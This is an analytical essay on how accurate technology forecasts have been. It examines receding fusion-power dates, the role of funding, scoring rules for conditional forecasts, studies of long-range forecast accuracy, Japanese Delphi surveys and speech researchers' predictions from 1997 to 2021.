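In 1955, Bhabha expected fusion power in 1975, 20 years later. In 1990, the panel aimed for 2025, which was 35 years away. The date had moved back 50 years in 35 years, faster than in the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, where it moves back one year each year.

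### The study of 45 publications

Takeda and colleagues searched for publications with estimates of how far away fusion was, and found 45 from 1986 to 2022. They sorted the estimates into those for a demonstration plant and those for a commercial one, then fitted a straight line and a curve to each group.

The study's main result is that thirty years ago, scientists thought fusion was 19.3 years away. Their estimate was 28.3 years twenty years ago, 27.8 years ten years ago and 17.8 years now. These figures match the curve for a demonstration plant in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Adding each figure to its year gives the date scientists expected.

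| Year of forecast | Years away | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Each date is a year later if we count back from 2023, when the study came out. Either way, the expected date receded by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second, then did not change for ten years. If scientists had always said fusion was thirty years away, the expected date would have receded by only 20 years between 1992 and 2012, rather than 29.

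Takeda and colleagues concluded that the joke is wrong and that progress toward fusion is accelerating. The first conclusion is fair if we take the joke literally. The second goes too far, because the curve measures scientists' opinions rather than technical progress. If we extend the curve, the expected wait for fusion falls to zero in 2031, even though the same curve puts scientists' 2022 estimate of fusion's arrival at 2040.

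The straight-line fits give weaker results. Their slopes, −0.25 for a demonstration plant and −0.43 for a commercial one, are not statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17 respectively, though one sentence in the study swaps the two.

For the demonstration plant, the published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.66 to +0.15 for the slope. This excludes a fixed date (a slope of −1) but not a date that stays a constant number of years away (a slope of 0). For the commercial plant, the interval is about −1.06 to +0.19, which excludes neither.

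### Weaknesses in the fusion data

Only two of the study's 23 statements about a demonstration plant come from before 2004, and none come from the 1990s. The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 therefore depends heavily on a single statement from 1989 that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that the statement's author may have been describing an earlier belief.

Without the 1989 statement, the slope for a demonstration plant changes from −0.25 to −0.57, with an interval of −1.02 to −0.12. This interval excludes 0, which would mean the plant stayed a constant number of years away, and only just includes −1, which would mean the predicted date stayed fixed. The straight-line test is therefore consistent with the joke only if the 1989 statement is included.

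The study misdates the panel's 2025 target, entering it as 20 years away in 2005 instead of 35 years away in 1990. Moving it to 1990 raises the curve's figure for 1992 from 19 years to 26, so the expected dates become 2018, 2033, 2040 and 2040. The dates still recede for twenty years and then stop, but they recede by less.

Dean's paper also causes a problem in the commercial data. He wrote that some people believed commercial fusion was still fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues entered this estimate twice, as 50 years and as 70, apparently getting the second figure by adding the twenty years until 2025.

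Their search was bound to find the joke because its terms included "years away" and "always years". Eleven of the 26 commercial entries repeat some version of it. One comes from a book that mentioned the idea that fusion is always fifty years away in order to dispel it. Another comes from an earlier publication that Takeda himself co-wrote, which mentioned the "longstanding quip".

Takeda and colleagues argue that writers choose which version of the joke to repeat, so the number reflects what they believe. This has some support, since the number fell from 50 in the jokes from 1996 to 2011 to 40 in those from 2014 and 2015, and to 30 in those from 2018 onward. Leaving out all eleven jokes changes the commercial slope to about −0.6, which is still not significant, so the jokes matter less than the shortage of early statements.

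Some entries also measure the wrong thing. The study treats "at least 25 years" as 25 years, although the writer may have expected 50. A 2020 entry gives the earliest date for a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions supply most of the heat, rather than a date for a power plant. In a 2022 entry, most fusion companies expected no grid power until the 2030s at the earliest, which the study records as eight years.

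Nearly half of the demonstration-plant statements come from 2020 to 2022, and several report the goals of companies or national programmes that were seeking money. Takeda, the study's first author, co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion engineering company, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. He therefore has an interest too, though this doesn't make his figures wrong.

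A date can also recede just because people repeat an old estimate, and the data contain a clear case. McCracken and Stott wrote in a 2005 book that a fusion plant could put electricity into the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition has the same sentence, which moved the date from 2035 to 2042. Takeda did something similar in May 2026, when he told Gizmodo that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That was the figure for 2022, so repeating it moved the date from 2040 to 2044.

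### The funding defence

Many fusion scientists say the early predictions failed because governments didn't pay for the work. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion was "funded at a sub-critical level" for much of that time. In his account, budgets rose during the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed when energy prices fell.

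The best evidence for this defence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan described five funding programmes and estimated when each would produce a demonstration plant, rather than giving a single date.

| Programme | Demonstration plant operating |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never |
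| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

The planners estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. They warned that the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering, and that a faster programme could be riskier.

Congress adopted the goal but never provided the money. A 1980 law called for a twenty-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about 2000, but Dean writes that the government never carried out the law's provisions. Budget requests for fusion fell from $483 million for 1985 to $333 million for 1987, according to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. By 1997 the budget was down to $225 million. The United States built only the first in the series of large machines that the planners thought necessary.

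The 1990 panel's plan also needed the annual budget to rise, from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but Congress cut it to $244 million that year. The planners' dates for 1998 and 2025 therefore both assumed funding that the program did not receive.

The funding defence is weaker for the older forecasts. In the surviving reports, neither Cockcroft nor Rose made his date depend on funding. Herman (1990) claims in *Fusion*, a history of the field, that scientists never blamed their failure to develop a reactor on a lack of government money. His claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's request for a much larger budget in the same year, but it suggests that the explanation became more popular later.

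A stronger objection is that funded fusion projects have also been late. In 2004 the United States government was paying to build the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser meant to ignite a pellet of fusion fuel. Dean reported that the goal was ignition around 2010, about six years away, but the facility first achieved it in December 2022, after eighteen years.

The schedule for ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, has slipped too. In 2018 its managers planned to switch it on in 2025, but in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation for fusion's delays.

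### Scoring a forecast that depends on funding

The 1976 plan contains forecasts that are conditional on funding from Congress. We score these as usual if Congress provides the money and leave them unscored if it doesn't.

If a forecast counted as a success whenever its condition went unmet, anyone could build a perfect record by promising fusion within a year of receiving a trillion dollars. But counting such a forecast as a failure would blame the planners for a decision Congress made.

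Under this rule, planners still get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. The score is (p − y)² if the funding arrives and zero if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability of a plant given the funding and y is the outcome (1 for a plant, 0 for none). The expected score is therefore the chance of funding multiplied by the usual expected score, and planners can't change that chance by altering p.

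Suppose a planner in 1976 gives a 60% chance of a fusion plant by 2000 if funding is aggressive and a 5% chance if it is low. Funding stays low and nobody builds a plant. The 60% forecast gets no score because its condition wasn't met. The 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.05², or 0.0025, which is very good.

Most people, however, want to know when fusion will actually arrive, so they also need the chance of each level of funding. If the planner thinks aggressive funding has a 20% chance, the overall chance of a plant by 2000 is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. This unconditional forecast scores about 0.03. If the planner had told the public "60%" without mentioning funding, the score would have been 0.36.

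The rule works only if planners state the condition beforehand, including how much money they need and by when. Otherwise they can blame any missed date on inadequate funding. Scorers should also report how many forecasts went unscored, because an expert whose conditions never hold has no track record, rather than a good one.

The 1976 planners stated their conditions beforehand. Actual funding fell far short of the aggressive programme, so their 1998 date can't be scored, and nobody knows whether $15 billion would have produced a plant by then. The actual programme was probably closest to their case of research funded at an arbitrary level, for which they said that a practical system might never come. That forecast has held up, but almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

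Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more conditional questions about AGI too, such as how the expected date would change with different levels of investment. They reason that officials can use a forecast more easily if it shows what their decisions would change.

### Fusion schedules in 2026

Private investment now allows a better test of the claim that fusion was delayed by a shortage of money. A chart in Paz-Soldan's article shows cumulative funding for fusion rising from around $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024. More than fifty companies are working on fusion. If the shortage was the main reason for past delays, dates given since about 2021 should be more accurate than earlier ones.

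The companies have not pushed back their dates so far. In 2022 most of them expected no grid power before the 2030s, and in September 2026 the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems was still giving the early 2030s as the date. But four years without a delay is weak evidence that the companies will meet their dates, which are still several years away.

Public programmes have mostly given later dates. The British government plans to complete a plant called STEP by 2040. In 2021 the American national academies proposed a pilot plant that would also be running by 2040. The European programme's 2019 schedule put its demonstration plant in the 2050s, and Japanese researchers said in 2022 that a Japanese demonstration plant should be feasible by the 2050s at the latest.

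Fusion scientists interviewed in 2026 were less precise. Tammy Ma, who directs the fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of Terra Fusion, thought that within ten years a machine would probably produce more energy than all its equipment used, and he expected large-scale deployment to follow. Paz-Soldan writes of a "decadal timescale", meaning a credible path to pilot plants, and doesn't promise that fusion will arrive in exactly ten years.

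Several of the remaining problems are engineering problems. The National Ignition Facility fires its lasers one to three times a day, but a power plant of that type would need about ten shots a second. Commercial plants must also make and recycle tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel, at rates nobody has demonstrated.

The public may be more hopeful than the specialists. Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity, and the most common answer, chosen by about 27%, was within ten years. He worries that people will expect fusion before the industry is ready to build it.

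We can check within a few years whether the date has stopped receding. If scientists still expect a demonstration plant in 2040, they should say in 2032 that it is about eight years away. If they say eighteen years instead, the date will have moved to 2050.

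## Whether technology forecasts improve when made closer to the date

The most direct evidence that technology forecasts improve closer to the date comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, a 2013 study by Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made eleven or more years ahead did. The 14% covers forecasts made eleven to twenty years ahead, because the researchers excluded longer ones as outliers.

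The team judged each forecast by the rule described earlier, which allows an error of 30% of the lead time either way. This allows 2.4 years for a forecast made eight years ahead and 4.5 years for one made fifteen years ahead. Distant forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors.

Forecasts made one to five years ahead succeeded about as often as those made six to ten years ahead. Because the allowed error grows with the lead time, typical errors, in years, shrank roughly in proportion to the lead time. Both the trend view and the constant-chance model predict this pattern. Under the constant-chance model, a forecaster who knows only the yearly chance of arrival and gives the median wait as her forecast will succeed 21% of the time at any lead time, because the chance that the event comes between 70% and 130% of the median wait is 2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3).

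The real forecasters beat 21% up to ten years ahead and fell short of it beyond that. The nearer forecasts therefore seem to have contained some information about timing, beyond a general sense of how long such things take. The 14% doesn't prove that the distant forecasts contained no such information, because the imaginary forecaster knows the true yearly chance, which real people have to guess.

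About six in ten forecasts made one to five years ahead still failed, which somewhat supports the short-notice view. But many of these misses may have been small, since a forecast made three years ahead counts as a failure even if the event comes only one year late.

### Distant forecasts with better records

Other researchers have found much higher success rates at even longer lead times. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list for a study he published in 2002. Muehlhauser (2016) describes their five-point scale in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The experts gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good prediction that had come true, a 3 to one that might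 still come true, a 4 to a wrong one, and a 5 to one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This standard was fairly strict, since a forecast with seven grades of 2 and one of 3 would fail with an average of 2.125. The experts gave some of their best grades to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication around the world and the pervasive use of computers in business. They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

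About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than 50% in other fields. Albright suggested that people could already see in 1967 that computers and communication equipment were steadily getting better and cheaper. If he was right, forecasters did best where they had a trend to follow, which supports the trend view.

Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in military technology. Their 81 forecasts came from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Graders scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with 0.5 for half true. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors had the highest average, 0.95, and those about weapons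 aimed at visible targets had the lowest, 0.50.

These results look far better than the 14% in Fye's study, but the two teams defined success differently. Kott and Perconti treated 2020 as a deadline, so a technology that arrived in 2005 counted as a success. They also gave full credit if anyone in any technologically advanced country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use, even if armies hadn't widely adopted it. This was reasonable because military adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology, but it made success easier.

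Kott and Perconti also excluded forecasts too vague to assess and works without enough technical detail, which probably favoured authors who knew the subject well. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so they had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. Their most generous measure counted a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced and was continuing, and 89% of the forecasts met that standard. Forecasts could meet it even if the technology had not arrived, so it does not test whether their dates were accurate.

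A smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite has a clearer baseline. In 1981, researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right only about 5% of the time, so the researchers' score was probably not just luck. But if most of the questions were easy, people without expertise might have done as well.

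### Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest series of national technology forecasts. Since 1971, its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Many move toward the majority, so the range of answers narrows between rounds even though nobody has received new evidence about the technology.

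Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) describes how twelve expert panels assessed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, which date from 1971 to 1992. The panels considered about 70% of the topics at least partly realised by the end of 2009. The share of fully realised topics grew with time, but the unrealised share stayed at about 30%, which suggests that those topics were either extremely hard or no longer worth pursuing.

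This success rate is weak evidence of how accurate the dates were. The panels didn't compare predicted dates with actual ones, because they often couldn't tell exactly when something had been achieved. The next table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical 1995 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2015, checked in 2025.

| Actual arrival | Fye's rule | Kott and Perconti's rule | Japanese panels' rule |
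|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Failure | Success | Success |
| 2012 | Success | Success | Success |
| 2018 | Success | Failure | Success |
| 2024 | Failure | Failure | Success |

The Japanese panels were also generous with partial credit. In 1992, experts predicted that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016, and in 2009 the panel considered this partly realised. It said the same of AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which experts had predicted for 2017. Both topics are on a list of thirteen that supposedly came true more than five years early, but all thirteen were only partly realised.

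In the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the share of topics fully realised after about twenty years appears to fall from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. This may not mean that experts became worse at forecasting, because later surveys included more questions about basic science. The apparent decline also depends on how partly realised topics are counted, since including them raises the shares to 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth.

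A later assessment gave almost the same overall result. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found that about 70% of 1,596 topics had been at least partly realised. The topics came from three surveys in the 1990s and early 2000s, including topics from the fifth survey that earlier panels had considered unrealised. Topics with an unclear definition counted as partly realised if people had achieved them "to some extent".

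Yokoo reports that topics the Japanese experts expected early were more likely to come true than those they expected late. This shows that the experts had some ability to tell near achievements from distant ones, which would help people prepare. But it doesn't show that their dates were more accurate for near events, because a topic predicted for 1999 had ten extra years to come true before the panels met, while one predicted for 2020 wasn't due for another decade.

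Some achievements also came earlier than the experts expected. Twenty to thirty percent of the topics they had predicted for after the assessment were already at least partly realised when it was made. In the fifth survey, this was true of 29 of the 46 life-science topics predicted for after 2010, but of only one or two topics each in energy and space. Yokoo thinks Delphi surveys handle sudden breakthroughs badly because the published date is a median, which doesn't reflect the views of a more farsighted minority.

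Experts who know a subject best may be too optimistic about it. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy studied Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998 and found that people who rated themselves as top experts tended to be more optimistic. He attributed this to their involvement in the field and said they often underestimated how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it. Similarly, in the corrected AI data, researchers trying to build AGI were the most likely to expect it soon.

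### Technologies that forecasters missed

All these success rates leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their own study, since failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as expecting one that never arrives. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten minor inventions but misses a major one would have a perfect record by their measure.

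In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked for such omissions in the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. In 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, its editors chose 40 technologies that they thought would soon have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. Funk excluded seven as too broad and looked up sales for the other 33, mostly for 2015. Four had sales above $10 billion, and 14 had sales below $100 million.

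The editors had missed eight technologies with sales above $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk blames the magazine's focus on university science. Its one-page descriptions emphasised academic researchers, while many of the technologies it missed came from companies improving and combining existing products. But he listed the omissions after he knew which technologies had succeeded, and nobody could have chosen all of them with only ten places a year.

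The magazine's older forecasts also look better than its newer ones. Six of the ten technologies from 2001 had sales above $1 billion by 2015, but none of those from 2005 did. The editors may have chosen better in 2001, but sales of those technologies also had four more years to grow. Forecasts of "soon" have no date, so they can appear more accurate just because they are older. Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data, but the field later produced today's chatbots.

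### Ranges that are too narrow

Kahn and Wiener were often wrong and far too confident. They wrote that responsible people thought each of their 100 innovations very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these judgements. According to Muehlhauser, they may have meant that 90 to 95% of the innovations would arrive, or only that most of them had a good chance of arriving.

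He prefers the bolder reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the innovations on their main list should have had probabilities above 83%. If they gave each innovation on the main list 90% and 45% arrived, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

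Modern experts make a similar mistake when they forecast numbers. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that when researchers check old forecasts of a technology's cost or performance, the true value too often lies outside the forecast range. Savage's team suspects that technical experts pay too little attention to changes outside the laboratory, such as shifts in policy, prices and public attitudes.

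Their remedy is to combine the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread, and to repeat the process. In their pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

Wider ranges are not necessarily better. Under the interval score, widening an 80% range by ten years improves the score only if it reduces the average miss by more than one year. The pilot shows that briefings make people less certain, but their effect on accuracy can be measured only against actual outcomes.

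### Why the studies teach so little

Muehlhauser searched for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that the old records were hard to learn from. He had also paid the team behind Fye's study to do another one on long-range forecasts, and found its results difficult to interpret too.

Vague wording can make forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but two sources for the real figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

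Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90% sure. And the studies rarely have a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. Fye's study did compare its forecasts with random ones, but Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by the method.

Few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check their work. Researchers today could have stronger incentives to be accurate, and they know more about calibration than people did in 1967, so it's unclear how much we can learn about them from older forecasters' failures. Muehlhauser also points out that the studies can't show why some groups of forecasts did better than others, because nobody assigned forecasters or methods at random.

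The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in his 2005 study of political and economic forecasts. Experts gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay the same, so Tetlock could compare their forecasts with random guesses. Their accuracy fell toward chance as lead times rose from one or two years to about three to five. Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than other people's accounts had led him to assume. But these were not technology forecasts, and few of the ten-year ones had come due by 2005.

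Holden Karnofsky, then Muehlhauser's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in 2022. He thought the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had predicted well enough that people shouldn't dismiss long-range forecasting. He added that AI forecasters now work more carefully, for example by surveying hundreds of researchers and writing reports that took thousands of hours, but he left open how much this improves their forecasts.

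One critic replied that it might make them worse, arguing that people who write official-looking reports care more about seeming respectable than about being right. The critic said that they open with a formal definition they don't really use, for example, and rely on government reviews shaped by academic politics. A defender of the reports pointed out that novelists are biased too, because they want to entertain. Neither offered scores to settle the matter. The novelists' record also has most of the weaknesses on Muehlhauser's list, since they seldom gave probabilities and there is no baseline to show how many of their successes were easy.

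### Forecasts of the same technology

Even a perfect version of Fye's study couldn't show that forecasts of a particular technology become more accurate as its arrival gets closer, because people make short-range and long-range forecasts about different things. For example, a company may predict a faster chip next year, while a futurist predicts hibernation in thirty years.

This could produce Fye's result by itself. Suppose forecasts of small improvements succeed 40% of the time and forecasts of new inventions succeed 10% of the time, whatever the lead time. If nine in ten short-range forecasts concern improvements and nine in ten long-range forecasts concern inventions, 37% of the short-range forecasts will succeed, compared with 13% of the long-range ones. These figures are almost the same as the real ones, even though neither kind of forecast in the example becomes more accurate closer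 to the date.

Conversely, experts might get steadily better at predicting when each technology will arrive, but stop making forecasts about the easy ones once everyone knows the dates. The remaining forecasts would be about difficult cases, and the average would not show the improvement.

Distinguishing these explanations requires forecasts of the same technology at several lead times, like the fusion dates and the surveys of speech researchers from 1997 to 2021. The Japanese surveys also repeated some topics. The table shows two that Yokoo traced across these surveys, with the predicted years remaining in brackets. Two dates appear where a survey asked about cancer in two fields.

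| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | Controlling traffic across a city |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Not listed | 1983 (12) |
| 1977 | 1993 (16) | 1996 (19) |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 (17 or 21) | 1997 (15) |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 (15 or 18) | 1998 (11) |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 (15 or 19) | 2003 (11) |

The cancer forecasts fit the receding-date view almost perfectly. Over 15 years the predicted date moved at least 14 years later, and in the ninth survey, published in 2010, the forecast for developing a suitable drug was 2023. The traffic forecasts were steadier for a decade but still proved too early. Between 1977 and 1987 the predicted date moved by only two years, and experts seemed to be settling on the late 1990s. In the 1992 survey the date moved to 2003, and the panels still considered the 1992 topic unrealised at the end of 2009.

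For cloning, however, a forecast made 26 years ahead was closer than one made shortly before the event. In 1971 experts predicted that scientists would be able to copy laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from such cells in 2015. Shortly afterwards, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way, though the experts may have had a routine technique in mind rather than a single sheep.

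Yokoo chose these topics to illustrate particular successes and failures, so they can't show which pattern is typical. Researchers could find out by following every repeated topic through all the surveys and comparing the forecast dates with the actual arrival dates, where these are known.

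## Speech researchers' predictions from 1997 to 2021

Unlike Fye's study, surveys of speech researchers include forecasts of the same milestones at several lead times. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield surveyed people at a leading workshop on automatic speech recognition. All five surveys included the same twelve statements, some of which describe technologies that have since arrived. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares the results.

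The statements ranged from everyday products, such as dictation software on most new PCs, to "No more need for speech research". Respondents wrote the year they thought each statement would come true, or an X for "never". Just under half of attendees replied in 1997 and 2003 (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). Later surveys added 18 statements, but the table covers only the original twelve.

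| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted date moved 18 years later, so the expected wait grew by six years. After the third survey, Moore concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (2011) that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past".

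The wait then fell by nine years between 2009 and 2015. In the 2016 edition of *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer suggest this was because Apple had launched its voice assistant, Siri, in 2011 and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had begun to transform the field. From 2015 to 2021 the wait hardly changed and the median date became five years later, but almost nobody still answered "never".

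A wish to please funders probably doesn't explain why the predicted dates moved later before 2009. Most respondents were anonymous, and those at the 1997 workshop found the results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies reacted badly. Moore published them only in 2005. The 2009 survey also found no link between how optimistic people were and how long they had worked in the field.

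### Problems with the survey data

The 2021 results come from only 21 people. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for each median would cover roughly the middle half of their answers. If 13% of the field thought a milestone would never arrive, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The sample may not have been typical, since 62% of respondents gave their names, compared with 11% in 2015. Different people answered each survey, so some changes in the results may reflect who took part rather than anyone changing their mind.

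Respondents also favoured round years. Their answers bunched at 2050 in each of the first four surveys, and five of the twelve medians in 2021 were 2030. One person in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

The published table contains a likely misprint for statement 3, that automatic captions are pervasive on television. It gives the 1997 median as 2010 but also as three years away, which would be 2000. The date is probably right and the wait should be 13 years, because the mean answer was 2031 and would still be about 2018 without the latest answer, the year 3001. If the 1997 median was 2010, the expected date moved back by two years before the 2003 survey, but if it was 2000, the date moved back by twelve.

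Means are also a poor guide here because they leave out respondents who answered "never". In 2003, 47% gave that answer when asked when people would create most text by speech recognition. The mean of the other answers was 2033, while the median, which appears to count "never" as later than any date, was 2100.

### Four milestones

The next table tracks four statements. The numbers in brackets are the years away and the share of respondents who answered "never". Moore first asked about hidden Markov models in 2003.

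| Survey | Transcription as accurate as an average human transcriber's | Ten-minute phone call with an unnoticed machine | Voice recognition common at home | Most systems have dropped hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 (23; 9%) | 2050 (53; 30%) | 2007 (10; 4%) | Not asked |
| 2003 | 2030 (27; 19%) | 2050 (47; 34%) | 2011 (8; 5%) | 2040 (37; 41%) |
| 2009 | 2035 (26; 19%) | 2050 (41; 36%) | 2020 (11; 10%) | 2033 (24; 29%) |
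| 2015 | 2030 (15; 4%) | 2035 (20; 5%) | 2022 (7; 6%) | 2025 (10; 9%) |
| 2021 | 2030 (9; 0%) | 2030 (9; 0%) | 2022 (1; 0%) | 2025 (4; 0%) |

Voice recognition became common at home sometime between 2015 and 2021. Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale in June 2015, according to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, and Moore and Marxer describe the milestone as a reality by 2021. The 1997 forecast was 8 to 14 years too early, and the 2003 forecast 4 to 10 years too early. The 2009 forecast was between one year too early and five years too late, and the 2015 forecast one to seven years too late. The forecasts improved as the milestone approached, although the errors shifted from too early to too late.

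Hidden Markov models were the standard method of speech recognition before neural networks. They represent speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing a short stretch of sound. Recognizers use them to find the chain that best explains a recording. In the 1990s Fred Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, compared them to the wheel. At first neural networks replaced only parts of the method. In 2017 a record-setting IBM system still had 32,000 outputs corresponding to hidden Markov model states.

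By 2025 researchers had largely moved to end-to-end models, which learn to turn sound into text directly. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) attributes most of the recent progress to these models. This describes the best systems, but the survey question was about the majority of systems. If most systems had switched by 2025, the 2003 forecast was at least 15 years too late, the 2009 forecast was at least eight years too late, and the 41% who said "never" in 2003 were wrong.

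For the phone conversation, respondents gave 2050 in three consecutive surveys. This would count as a fixed date under the slope test, but 2050 was also a round year where answers clustered. Between 2009 and 2021, the predicted date became 20 years earlier. Moore and Marxer think large language models and convincing synthetic speech probably explain the change.

The evidence that a machine has met this condition is much more limited than the evidence for transcription. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a dialogue system so lifelike that it raised concerns about deceiving users. But a demonstration doesn't show that ordinary people would be fooled for ten minutes. A proper test would connect people to either a person or a machine, without warning them that they might be talking to a machine, and ask afterwards whether they had noticed anything. If a system could pass such a test in 2026,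 the 2050 forecasts were at least 24 years too late.

### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 a Microsoft team claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that its system transcribed phone conversations as well as professionals do. Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The team tested the system on recordings from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

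To measure human accuracy, Microsoft included the recordings in the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each segment and another corrected it. The machine made slightly fewer errors on both sets. On Switchboard, the difference was about 21 words in 21,400.

IBM researchers thought Microsoft had set the human standard too low. Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three transcribers with good records, had a fourth check their work, and compared the best of the three with IBM's system (*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017).

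| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that no system had yet reached parity on Switchboard, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". They compared systems with the best transcriber, whose work a colleague had checked, but the survey question was about an average individual transcriber. By that standard, IBM's system had narrowly passed on Switchboard, with a word error rate of 5.5% against the transcribers' 5.7%, but had failed badly on CallHome. IBM had also chosen its transcribers for their past work, so an average transcriber would probably have done worse.

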